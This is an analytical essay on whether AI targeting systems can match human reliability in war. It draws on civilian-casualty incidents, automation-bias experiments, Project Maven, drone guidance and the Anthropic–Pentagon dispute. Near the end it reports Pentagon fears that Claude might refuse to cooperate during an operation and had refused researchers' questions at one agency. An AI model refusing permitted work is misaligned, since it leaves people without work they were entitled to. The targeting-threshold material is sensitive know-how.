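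General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, explained in November 2015 how the crew came to target the hospital. The aircraft's targeting system first pointed at an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed at the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. CENTCOM blames human error, fatigue, and failures of procedure and equipment. It also reports that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it found that no one intentionally attacked a hospital and so concluded that there was no war crime.

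On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found that the people directing the strike had watched the car for eight hours and wrongly concluded that it was about to be used in an attack. The investigator attributed the deaths to mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law.

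The team also misjudged who was near the car. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the investigator, studying the video carefully and without the pressure of the moment, found evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Support teams could add information only through a chat channel.

Lack of time helps to explain the Vincennes case, but it explains Kabul less well. The final decision in Kabul was hurried, but the team had already watched for eight hours and misread more innocent movements as time passed. In all three cases, people formed an early view of the target and then gave too little weight to evidence against it. These cases don't show how often that happens, because investigators study disasters and not the thousands of occasions on which a crew corrected a wrong first impression.

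### Shares that are not error rates

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, studied military records of incidents in which US forces had harmed civilians, and found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties they caused. Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. As worded, this can hardly be right, because the UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 67% of the civilian deaths in 2009 to the Taliban and other insurgents, and 25% to the government and its foreign allies. The figure fits much better as a share of the casualties caused by US forces, as in Lewis's study.

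Lewis's finding shows that recognition errors matter about as much as all other causes of civilian harm together, such as stray bombs and unseen bystanders. It doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people. If 100 attacks harmed civilians and 50 of them were misidentifications, the error rate would be 0.5% out of 10,000 total attacks, but 5% out of 1,000.

Figures on friendly fire also don't show how often people make errors. Trabucco and Heller report that in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost, or 77%. The share is so high partly because the Iraqi army destroyed only eight. If it had destroyed 100, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 21% of the losses. Trabucco and Heller also cite research that traces 80 to 85% of such accidents to errors of human thinking. That figure is useful for preventing accidents, but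 it doesn't show how many correct decisions people made for each wrong one.

In late 2006, a US Army mental-health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, and the results are sometimes used as evidence about soldiers' conduct. 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten respondents said they had mistreated a non-combatant, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Those who reported a lot of anger were about twice as likely to report such mistreatment.

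These answers give good reason to doubt that soldiers always act as their training requires. They probably understate mistreatment, since some people hide what they did even in an anonymous survey. But the survey didn't measure mistaken attacks, and a soldier who despises civilians may still recognise them. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, so many such cases may never reach the records that analysts use.

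### Experiments on fear, fatigue and expectation

In a laboratory, researchers know what every target was, so they can count correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers respond to suspects on video, who either had a gun and fired or had none and surrendered. In some sessions, a cannon shot small plastic bullets at the officers. With the cannon on, the officers shot more often at surrendering suspects and aimed less accurately. They looked at the same parts of the scene as they did without the cannon, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see.

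A Norwegian experiment, published by Rolf Larsen in 2001, tested 44 military cadets after several days of exercises with almost no sleep. Their instructors ordered them to fire at what the cadets believed were dummies, but the researchers had replaced the dummies with living people and made the weapons harmless. Although the people moved, 59% of the cadets pulled the trigger. The cadets had been told that the targets were dummies and were obeying an order, so the result can't be used as the rate at which tired soldiers shoot civilians. It suggests that exhausted people can fail to act on evidence in front of them.

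Expectation can mislead even rested people. Trabucco and Heller describe experiments in which people who were holding a gun were more likely to think that someone else was holding one. They also cite evidence that gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to mistake an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. A tank gunner has to look for targets, operate the gun and listen to the commander at the same time, and each extra task leaves less attention for recognizing targets.

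The direction of these effects is believable, but the error rates depend on how hard the researchers made the task. If people erred once in 1,000 decisions, a study in which 100 participants each made 20 decisions would record about two errors, too few to compare fear with calm. Researchers therefore choose brief, blurred or ambiguous images that produce more mistakes. An error rate of 25% in such a study might correspond to 1% at a checkpoint in daylight, or to 40% in an ambush at night.

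### Why no single human error rate exists

Even the count of civilians attacked is incomplete, because armies often describe their mistakes as successes at first. In the first official account of the Vincennes attack, the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the later investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon insisted for weeks that the mission had succeeded (Michigan Public, 2021).

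In March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 medics and other emergency workers near Rafah in Gaza. The Israeli military first said that suspicious vehicles had approached without lights, but a video from a dead medic's phone showed ambulances with their lights flashing. After an inquiry, the military said in April that a commander had failed to recognise the ambulances, partly because of poor visibility at night. It also acknowledged professional failures and said that an officer had given an incomplete report. The Palestine Red Crescent rejected the inquiry's findings.

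Outsiders had strong evidence in each of these cases. If the victims had been a farmer's family in a remote valley, the first report might never have been corrected. RAND's 2022 review of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, requested by Congress, found that military assessments could miss or exclude information from outside the armed forces.

The undercount may be very large. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the American-led coalition acknowledged. The areas they visited may not have been typical of the whole campaign, and some of the dead were bystanders near lawful targets. But an army that used its own records as the human baseline could make its soldiers look many times more accurate than they were.

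Correct decisions to hold fire are even harder to count. The Vincennes investigation provides rare but partial figures. In the month before the attack, American ships in the area challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but most were probably never close enough to worry a crew. A baseline would need the number of airliners that looked threatening at first and were then correctly identified, which nobody recorded.

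Even if every error were counted, the rate would vary with the orders soldiers were given. In July 2009 the American general Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan houses. The UN's count of civilians killed by the government and its allies fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009, even though the fighting had grown. Other changes may have contributed, but the soldiers probably had not become much better at recognising civilians within a few months, so the stricter rules seem to have reduced the number they killed.

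Training can also change the error rate. Adam Biggs and colleagues found in 2015 that practice at stopping an action already under way led people to shoot fewer civilians in a simulation. An advocate of learning-based weapons could choose an exhausted conscript as the human standard, while an opponent could choose a rested crew with good video and a lawyer beside them. Both are realistic, so a comparison has to specify which people it means and what orders they are under. Experts disagree about the right answers on proportionality, so there is no agreed way to score people's judgments of it.

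### The Patriot shootdowns

Many human decisions about targets already depend on a machine's recommendation. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with hand-written rules, and can fire automatically or on its crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found several causes: the classification rules were too broad, the aircraft's friendly identification signal wasn't working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that could have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired. The inquiry thought the Patriot would probably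 have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The human safeguard failed because the people in charge misunderstood what readying the launchers would do.

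These incidents also show how much an error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one in 20,500 friendly flights but 18% of the system's 11 engagements. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were very rare compared with friendly flights.

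*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its three case studies of automation bias. In the Army incident, the Tornado's crew died because people acted on wrong information from a machine, but the airliner's passengers died in the Navy incident even though the machine's altitude reading was right. Simply teaching crews to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and made the other worse.

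### Advice from a robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them. The 135 participants in the first experiment imagined operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its opinions were random.

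Participants were right 72.1% of the time before they heard the robot. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. If they began equally accurate in both situations, the robot's disagreement made them abandon about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They could therefore still partly tell when they had been right, but not well enough to avoid being misled by bad advice.

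Participants had some reason to think the robot knew better if they were barely sure of what they had seen and considered it a competent partner. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with, and people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed theirs more often. Participants were also more willing to abandon "enemy" than "civilian", so the advice was somewhat more effective at stopping an attack than at starting one. The task tested memory for symbols, which is very different from studying a drone's video for an hour.

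A second experiment used virtual robots that looked human to varying degrees. Participants again reversed their decisions most of the time when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one. Making a military system look less like a person would therefore probably not stop people from deferring to it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) examined instead who is most likely to rely too much on a machine. The experiment gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

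Armies that plan to give operators a short introduction to AI might make them more trusting without making them better judges. The evidence for this is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, and those people may have differed in other ways. They also surveyed the general public, whereas soldiers who have used a system for months will have seen some of its mistakes.

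Long experience with an adviser may not stop people from being influenced by its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed all the civilians, 48% of the cadets moved towards it (49% with the robot and 48% with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answers again.

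The near-identical shares suggest that apparent deference to machines may partly be deference to any trusted adviser. But the experiment was small, and it had no group that reconsidered the question without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

People can also keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images with the help of a biased AI system and accepted advice that was noticeably wrong. In one experiment, those who had used the system still made the same kind of error at a high rate after it was removed. If soldiers react similarly, testers who want an independent human baseline should not recruit from units that have used the machine for a year.

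### What human approval can catch

Governments often describe human approval as the safeguard that makes a targeting system acceptable. Its value depends on how many of the machine's errors the person stops, and the rates from the robot experiment give a rough idea of how many more could get through if the person defers to the machine. Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are civilian. An officer who judged each vehicle without seeing the machine's opinion, and was as accurate as the experiment's participants, would reject about 36 of the 50. If she saw the machine's opinion and deferred to it as often as the participants did, she would reject only 17, and the other 33 civilian vehicles would be attacked.

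Her approval still lowers the share of attacks that are mistaken from 5% to about 3.6%. Without the machine's advice, she would have lowered it to 2%, but she would also have rejected about 265 of the 950 lawful targets instead of about 75. A commander might therefore prefer the officer who defers to the machine. Real officers with good video should do better than people guessing at half-remembered symbols, so the pattern applies to them but the exact figures do not.

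An officer's approval adds little if she has no independent evidence. If she looks at the same unclear image that caused the network's error, she may well make the same mistake. A second camera, a list of protected buildings or a call to troops nearby would give her a better chance of catching the error. After Kunduz, the US military began loading its no-strike list into aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages during the flight. The officer also needs enough time, and the Patriot crew had only about a minute.

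Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself. The Patriot case only partly supports this. The crew trusted the system too much, but there would have been no error to trust if it had classified the Tornado correctly. Better operators can't make up for every bad recogniser, especially one that produces more recommendations than they can check.

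Asking officers to write down their own judgement before they see the machine's is sensible but unlikely to be enough. Participants in the robot experiment did this and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Armies could instead measure how often officers catch the machine's errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them, and an army could insert known civilian vehicles among the targets that officers review in exercises. If officers approved 15 of 50 of these vehicles, the army would know that their review misses about 30% of such errors in those conditions. Officers who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than they would on the tenth night of an offensive, so the miss rate in combat could be higher.

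## Whether machines will reach human reliability

People make deadly mistakes about targets, and they miss many of a machine's mistakes when they are supposed to check its work. Some scholars therefore expect machines to do better on their own one day. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks autonomous weapons could spare so many civilians that using them would become "a moral requirement". Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" before such weapons follow the law of war better than soldiers ever will. Trabucco and Heller make the narrower claim that machines will eventually outperform soldiers in at least some combat situations.

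Trabucco and Heller list Arkin's reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for more information even if the delay gets it destroyed. Its sensors will eventually be much better than human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources, faster. It feels no fear, anger or exhaustion, and it is free of scenario fulfillment, the distortion that medical specialists suspected in the Vincennes case. Robots working beside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes, although that wouldn't make the robots more accurate.

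The argument for machine superiority has roughly this form:

1. People often make mistakes about targets, and armies can do little to change that.
2. Machines make fewer mistakes as the technology develops, and they will go on improving.
3. Soldiers and machines do the same task, so it makes sense to compare their error rates.
4. A machine that beats people in tests will also beat them in war.
5. So machines will eventually make fewer mistakes than people in war.

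Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has made the systematic comparison this argument needs. They propose listing the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measuring how well soldiers and machines do each one, and estimating how far both could improve. Researchers could then identify the situations in which each does better. The programme is sensible, but the conclusion remains a forecast until someone carries it out.

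### Whether soldiers can improve

Trabucco and Heller's example of the grass-cutting women comes from a real incident. American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook the women for men because they were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them, and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all aged between six and seventeen.

Heller doubts that better training would prevent such mistakes. He cites a 1993 experiment in which naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios, using radar emissions, airline schedules, radio replies, and changes in height and speed. The officers gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and remembered it better. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller also cites a US Army paper on the usual remedies, such as considering the opposite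 of what one is about to decide. These take time, which soldiers in a firefight may not have.

This is good evidence that armies can't easily change how individual soldiers think, but they can reduce mistakes in other ways. Stricter rules on air strikes seem to have cut civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2009 without changing how pilots think. Heller accepts that changing the setting of a decision can help, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food first, but he says soldiers can't choose the setting of combat. Their commanders can control some of it, though, including how long crews work, what video they receive, whether a second team checks the target, and when anyone may fire. The human error rate that machines have to beat may therefore be falling.

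### Whether machines will keep improving

Heller argues that machines already recognise objects as well as people do. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security scanner that recognises certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that both figures come from the companies' own material. The scanner's figure is from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. They call the insistence that machines will outperform people in battle "an article of faith".

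They are right about these two figures. Even if we accept the 95% figure, it would be poor for a weapon used where there are few fighters. In the village example, half the people such a recogniser flagged were civilians.

Academic research gives the optimists better support. In 2021 the vision researcher Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images of everyday objects. Ninety people made 85,120 judgements, seeing each picture for about a fifth of a second. The best networks beat them on most of the sets. Networks that Geirhos tested a few years earlier had done much worse than people on distortions missing from their training, so machines have improved at recognising unfamiliar images. But the people in the 2021 study had no chance to look twice, and nobody was trying to hide the objects.

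The networks also tended to fail on different images from those people found hard, which makes their mistakes harder for a commander to foresee.

A trained model can also misjudge a vehicle because of its surroundings. If most vehicles on muddy ground in its training images were tanks, the model can treat muddy ground as evidence that a vehicle is a tank. This is very similar to assuming that a vehicle is military merely because it is in a combat area, which Trabucco and Heller say an autonomous weapon will not do.

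Past improvement also doesn't show where improvement will stop. Suppose a drone mistakes 10% of civilian vehicles for targets today, and people mistake 2%. If the drone's error rate falls by a fifth each year, it will match people in a little over seven years. But some errors may be impossible to remove, for example because a tarpaulin hides a truck's load. If 3% of vehicles are like that, and developers remove a fifth of the other errors each year, the drone's error rate will never fall below 3%. After two years, the rate would be 6.4% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. Testers would need thousands of trials to tell these apart, so they could easily conclude that the drone will soon match people when it never will.

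### Whether recognising surrender is a simple task

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, doubts that machines can pick out lawful targets at all. He says their sensors may show that something is a person, but not much else. The law also has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and the common sense that soldiers use on a battlefield may require more computation than is practical.

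Machine learning has weakened the objection about code, because developers can train a model on labelled examples instead of writing a definition. But someone still has to decide how to label each example. Sharkey's doubt about common sense remains serious for small drones, which can't carry the computers that the most capable AI models run on.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a more specific problem. The signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so he thinks that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Heller replies that a soldier's legal protection depends only on what he does. A soldier who privately wants to stop fighting but gives no sign is still a lawful target, while one who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. A machine therefore only has to recognise a limited number of signs, such as raised hands or a white flag.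 Heller argues that people are also bad at detecting faked surrenders, since otherwise nobody would still try them.

Heller is right that the law doesn't require mind-reading, but he makes recognizing surrender sound too easy. The Red Cross commentary he quotes introduces raised hands with the words "in general", which suggests that other signs count too. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Russian soldier, alone in a trench near Bakhmut, had begged a Ukrainian drone for his life with gestures. The crew watching the video understood him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. A drone trained to recognize only raised hands and white flags might have killed him.

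Schwarz and Renic add that human actions are still hard for computers to recognise. The same action can look very different when two people perform it, two different actions can look alike, and the camera's angle and the weather can make recognition harder. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law also protects, may make no sign.

Heller concedes that people would do better than machines in some cases. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that if the guns look real, a person could understand better than a machine that the children are playing. He then changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. Heller thinks this soldier would very likely make a serious mistake.

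Heller usefully warns against comparing machines with ideal soldiers, but he makes conditions harder only for the soldier. A fair comparison would also include mud on the machine's lens and a camera angle missing from its training images. Schwarz and Renic also object, in general terms, that he compares flawed people with an ideal machine.

Armies will probably also give machines and soldiers different missions, and this can distort a comparison of their records. Suppose soldiers make mistakes in 1% of attacks in open country and 6% of attacks in towns, while drones make mistakes in 2% and 8%. The drones are worse in both places. But if nine in ten drone attacks are in open country and nine in ten soldiers' attacks are in towns, the drones' overall error rate is 2.6% and the soldiers' is 5.5%. Anyone who looked only at the totals would think the drones were about twice as reliable.

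### Project Maven and the analysts

Project Maven is an American programme whose software finds objects in drone and satellite images and suggests targets to officers. In February 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek published a rare direct comparison from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

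Bloomberg's figures don't include the number of images, but a gap of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the analysts and the software each looked at only 50. A bigger problem is that the figures don't include false alarms. A system that finds 60% of tanks and never mistakes a tractor for one might be safer for civilians than an analyst who finds 84% but sometimes makes that mistake. Analysts may also do worse in snow.

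These numbers describe software from more than two years ago, so they don't measure Maven's current performance. In the best-known later result, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in August 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison indicates a large gain in efficiency but provides almost no information about how often the targets were correct.

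Bloomberg also quoted an officer who reckoned he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target, down from two minutes. He described the work as a rapid "Accept, Accept, Accept", which Schwarz and Renic take as evidence of what such systems are really for. They argue that critics and supporters should judge a system by what it does in practice, which here is to speed up the approval of targets. The pace is worrying, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If the officer used to spend most of the two minutes copying coordinates between programs, he may check each target as carefully as before.

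### Software that plans attacks

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which officers and software solved the same battle-management problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a target. In September Major General Robert Claude said the software had produced plans within seconds, while people took about 16 minutes, but that its plans were not necessarily viable. For example, a plan might be impossible to carry out with the weapons available.

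After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. If that holds up, it is strong evidence for the optimists, because in less than a year the software went from making doubtful plans to making far better ones than people did.

There are reasons to be cautious about the DASH result. The Air Force compared the best software with people in general, and the best human team may have scored much higher than 48%. Luck may also explain part of the best program's lead, since it was chosen from several. The Air Force was also reporting on its own experiment. More importantly, a tactically valid plan can still send suitable aircraft to destroy the wrong building. The software in DASH was solving a planning problem, so its score doesn't show whether it could tell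 a civilian truck from a military one.

### Better aim in Ukraine

In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. A month later, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. None of these researchers sells drones, but Bondar relied largely on accounts from people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, not on a controlled comparison. Crews may also save the guided drones for their best opportunities.

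A large improvement is still plausible, because guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link. But in most of these attacks a pilot chose the target. The figures measure how often the drone hit the chosen object, so a hit on a school bus would count as a success if the pilot had mistakenly chosen it.

Better aim can increase the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose pilots choose the wrong object 5% of the time and launch 1,000 drones. If 15% hit, the drones strike 150 objects, including seven or eight mistakes. If 75% hit, they strike 750 objects, including 37 or 38 mistakes. The share of mistakes is the same, so an army that stopped after 150 hits would make no more mistakes than before. It would also lose fewer drones on the way, so fewer might fall on houses. Better guidance therefore helps civilians if the army uses it to launch fewer drones, but probably not if the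 army uses it to attack more.

### Capability without dependability

General-purpose AI models are improving faster than almost all drones, and optimists might cite them as a sign of how reliable machines will become. METR, an American research organisation, measures this progress by timing skilled people on software tasks, then estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, that length was 4 hours 49 minutes. It fell to 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3 hours at 80%.

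The comparison between the models is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates and considers values above 16 hours unreliable. The 80% limit grew almost sevenfold, so dependability improved. But each model was dependable only on tasks much shorter than the longest it could sometimes complete.

An 80% success rate is still very low for a weapon. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

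odds of success = (length at 50% ÷ length of task)ᵇ

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so for Mythos Preview (16 ÷ 3)ᵇ = 4, and *b* is about 0.83. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, for which the formula gives a task length of about 4 minutes for Mythos Preview and about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. These figures are illustrations, not METR's results, because they extrapolate the curve far beyond what its data can support. They show how a model that completes a two-day job half the time might be 99% reliable only on jobs of a few minutes.

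METR's tasks don't measure targeting, though. A person can recognise a tank in a second, so targeting doesn't require a long time horizon. A model writing software can usually run it, see an error message and try again, but a drone can't undo a strike. An enemy may also camouflage targets to fool the model, which nobody does with programming tasks. METR counts each task only as a success or a failure, so its results don't separate the equivalent of a missed target from that of a mistaken attack. The small network on a drone is also very different from the models METR tests, and it may be more dependable at its own narrow task than they are at theirs, or less.

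### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Its chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are "simply not reliable enough" for this use. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.) He said such weapons may yet prove critical for national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable.

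Amodei's statement deserves some weight because a company usually knows its product's faults and gains little by publicizing them. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Amodei gave no error rates, and his claim covers only general-purpose models.

According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". When talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it keep the company's products out of military contracts. The Pentagon's case was also partly about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that officials showed Claude had refused to answer researchers'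 questions at one agency. Anthropic worried that the model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon worried that it would not work when needed, so an army testing such a model would have to measure both kinds of failure.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ruling that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still thought the designation was justified because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

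On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called the company "definitely" a risk in a television interview (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

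Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems. No judge has ruled on whether any company's model can choose targets accurately. The appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon's fears about Claude were reasonable. A model can fail in both of the ways the two sides described.

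### Comparing teams instead of machines and people

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood proposes judging reliability by comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. Wood thinks comparing a machine directly with a person is a mistake. A rifle jams less often in the desert if the marine carrying it keeps the sand out, so no single reliability figure for the rifle applies to every user. Autonomous weapons depend on people even more. Wood estimates that a robot rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, and their skill would affect how well it performed.

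His proposal fits the decision that commanders face. They choose between sending a team with a drone and a team with a howitzer, rather than between a machine and a person. They face a similar question under the legal duty to take precautions, which covers the choice of weapon. Comparing teams also takes into account how well people judge when to use a weapon. Suppose a drone makes mistakes in 0.5% of attacks in open country and 10% in towns. A team that uses it only in open country may make fewer mistakes than soldiers with rifles, even though the drone's average error rate across both settings is high.

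But comparing teams makes testing harder. A result from an expert crew may not apply to the hurried crew that replaces it six months later, so testers would have to repeat the trials with ordinary crews. Skill also can't make up for faults nobody knows about. A marine can see sand in a rifle, but even an excellent drone crew can't see that its network treats churned mud as a sign of a tank. Testers would need to measure the network separately to find out what the crew has to guard against.

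Error rates per attack, even for whole teams, can also hide a rise in total harm, as with the better-aimed drones in Ukraine. Drone teams that halve their error rate but attack four times as often make twice as many mistaken attacks. Whether that is worse depends partly on what the extra attacks achieve, but comparing only percentages would not show the increase.

### Which humans

"Human-level" can mean the level of the average soldier, the best soldier or the best-equipped one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that average crews make mistakes in 4% of attacks, the best crews in 1%, and average crews with sharper video and twice as long to decide in 2%. A drone with a 3% error rate would be more reliable than the first group but less reliable than the other two.

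The right comparison depends on what would happen without the drone. If it would replace ordinary crews in ordinary conditions, the fair standard is their average error rate, including errors caused by tiredness and poor video. If an army would otherwise send its best crew, as it might for a strike in a crowded city, the drone has to make fewer errors than that crew. If the army would otherwise not attack at all, no human error rate is relevant, and the whole 3% is additional risk to civilians.

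The machine should be compared with the best-equipped crew because much of its promised advantage comes from its equipment. Arkin expects machines to have better sensors and faster access to information, but an army could give soldiers many of these advantages too. Suppose drones with new thermal cameras make half as many mistakes as soldiers with old binoculars. Testers should give the soldiers the same thermal pictures and rerun the trials before crediting the software. If the soldiers then do as well as the drones, the army could get the same accuracy by buying cameras and letting people choose the targets. It might still want the drones where enemy jamming would cut off the soldiers' pictures.

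## How errors should be weighed

A drone that makes fewer mistaken attacks than soldiers do may also miss more of the enemy, so somebody has to decide whether the tradeoff is acceptable. Engineers and economists usually compare such options by expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, as in Wallach's formula for risk.

### How sure a weapon should be

Suppose an army considers one mistaken attack 20 times as bad as one missed target, and let *p* be the probability that the object in front of a drone is a lawful target. If the drone attacks, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − *p*). If it flies on, the expected harm is *p*, since it may be leaving a lawful target alone. Attacking does less expected harm when

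20 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 20 ÷ 21, or about 95.2%.

For any other cost ratio *r*, the cut-off is *r* ÷ (*r* + 1):

| Missed targets that are as bad as one mistaken attack | Attack only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The weighting can also be calculated from the threshold. If a drone's scores are accurate probabilities (often they aren't), an army that sets the threshold at 0.75 is treating a mistaken attack as only three times as bad as a missed target, whether or not anyone intended that.

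The cut-off applies to each attack separately, because a good average can include attacks that fall well short of it. Suppose a drone makes 90 attacks at 99.5% certainty and ten at 60%. The average is about 95.6%, which is above the cut-off, but the army should expect about 4.5 mistakes, four of them from the ten doubtful attacks. Without those ten, it would miss six more lawful targets and avoid four mistaken attacks, which is well worth it if one mistaken attack counts as much as 20 missed targets.

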